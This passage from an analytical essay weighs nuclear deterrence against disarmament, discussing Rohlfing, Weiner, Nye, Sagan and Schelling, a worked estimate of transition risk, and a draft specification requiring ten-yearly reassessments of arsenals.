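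The premise that any system can fail therefore holds, but it applies to a ban as well as to deterrence, so by itself it favours neither. The premise that a failure of deterrence could bring civilisation down is well supported for disruption that lasts decades, but uncertain for anything longer. This makes Rohlfing's conclusion stronger if "collapse" means decades of ruin than if it means the permanent end of civilisation.

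Many defenders of deterrence would accept all this but reply that states have no choice. Weiner disputes this in her discussion of "narratives about necessity". Their reply rests on realism, the theory that states in a world without a government must protect themselves by whatever means they can. She regards realism as a set of beliefs with a particular history, not a law of international life. In her view, deterrence persists because officials learn it, practise it and teach it to their successors. They refine it when circumstances change, but it is "never judged against other alternatives".

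She adds that supporters of deterrence can explain away its failures. After President Putin put Russian nuclear forces on alert in February 2022, some people counted the threat as a success because NATO sent no troops to Ukraine, but Weiner counts it as a failure because NATO countries sent increasingly sophisticated weapons. If supporters can claim success whatever NATO does, the case is not evidence that deterrence works.

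Her explanation of why deterrence persists is not evidence that deterrence is wrong. Air traffic controllers also learn their procedures from their predecessors, and the procedures work well. Her claim that nobody compares deterrence with alternatives is also too sweeping, because Nye considers abolition and gives reasons to doubt that it is possible soon. But she is right that the burden of proof should lie with governments. A government that imposes a risk of catastrophe on other countries on the grounds that it has no choice should be able to show that it has looked for alternatives.

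### An achievable alternative and the way to it

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that states can build a system that cannot fail catastrophically, since both a ban and a very small arsenal were judged "unproven". Rohlfing herself calls the goals formidable.

An unproven possibility can still create a duty to investigate. A doctor who has only a dangerous treatment may have to keep using it, but should keep looking for a safer one. Under Nye's rule of prudence, when a good result depends on a long chain of uncertain events, governments should have a reasonable prospect of success before they act. By this rule, they should pursue negotiations about small arsenals and research on verification now, since little is lost if these fail, but should not dismantle the last submarine that can survive an attack until rivals are ready to do the same.

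The transition itself could be the most dangerous period. Nye describes a "valley of vulnerability", in which a country that is close to getting nuclear weapons may be less secure than before it started. A country that is close to giving them up might be similarly vulnerable, with too few weapons to deter an attack and no working system to replace them.

A dangerous transition to a ban might be worth accepting if the ban lowers the yearly risk for long enough. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.25 per cent a year under deterrence, as in the earlier worked example, and 0.05 per cent under a ban. If the transition added a one-off risk of 4 per cent, the total risk would be lower with the ban after about 20 years. If it added 20 per cent, that would take about 110 years. The people who made the change would bear most of the danger, and later generations would receive most of the benefit. This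 is the reverse of the Faustian bargain, and it helps to explain why leaders put off disarmament.

The draft specification's limit of 1 per cent also applies to failures during a transition, so later benefits could not justify a dangerous one. This protects the people alive at the time, but it could keep the world in a system that is worse in the long run. If no transition could meet the limit, a government that cared about later generations would have good reason to choose the safest one available, because staying with deterrence would fail the standard too.

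### Between reform and abolition

Sagan's contribution to the 2023 symposium avoids a choice between keeping deterrence for good and giving it up at once. He agrees with Nye's practical principles for avoiding nuclear war, and like Nye he opposes unilateral American disarmament. But he is surprised that Nye does not argue more forcefully for disarmament as a serious goal, and he adds five principles of his own:

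- Stop basing deterrence on the mass killing of civilians, and threaten an enemy's military forces and leaders instead.
- Never plan to use a nuclear weapon on a target that conventional weapons could destroy.
- Never target civilians, even in reprisal for an attack on one's own.
- Threaten nuclear retaliation only against nuclear attacks.
- Work in good faith towards global nuclear disarmament.

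He gives three reasons for pursuing disarmament. The United States has ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires it. Visible progress encourages other countries to help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. And even well-run deterrence could end in war through accident or misperception. He compares relying on deterrence to walking across thin ice, where having got this far doesn't prove that the ice will hold.

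Sagan also answers Schelling, who feared that the first country to rearm in a disarmed world could use its weapons with impunity. Sagan points out that countries with strong conventional forces could still strike back. This weakens Schelling's argument, because a leader with four bombs might hesitate to use them against an alliance that could destroy his army and remove him from power. But a country losing a conventional war would still have an incentive to rearm, since the threat of more conventional war would do little to deter it.

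Sagan's rules on targeting would make deterrence more just, but it would still not meet the design standard. If leaders obeyed the rules, fewer cities would burn and less soot would reach the stratosphere. But anyone applying the standard has to assume that a leader might disobey, and the rules do not limit the number of warheads. Threatening enemy leaders could also make them launch early for fear of losing control of their forces. Sagan recognises this danger and accepts it, because he considers threats against whole populations both wrong and increasingly hard to believe.

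Weiner raised a further difficulty at the Carnegie Council event with Sagan. A careful first strike might spare civilians, but nuclear deterrence also involves threatening worse strikes later, and at some point those would kill huge numbers of civilians. She did not believe that any official American review of nuclear policy had explained how to control that escalation. Sagan conceded that the tendency exists, but replied that reducing the role of nuclear weapons would make deterrence more ethical and that deterrence does not have to depend on harm to civilians. A former American nuclear commander had written that the risk of unavoidable collateral damage helps to deter enemies. Sagan objected that if a government uses that damage for deterrence, it is no longer collateral.

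Sagan's position fits the best-supported parts of Rohlfing's argument. Governments have a duty to later generations, deterrence endangers those generations, and no proven replacement exists yet, so it is reasonable to make deterrence less dangerous while working to replace it. The weakness of Sagan's position is that "good faith" has no deadline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and its nuclear-armed members can always claim that they are still trying. The draft specification would make that claim easier to check by requiring a reassessment every ten years, in which a government would have to report how much damage its arsenal could do, what alternatives it had examined since the last assessment, and why it had rejected them.
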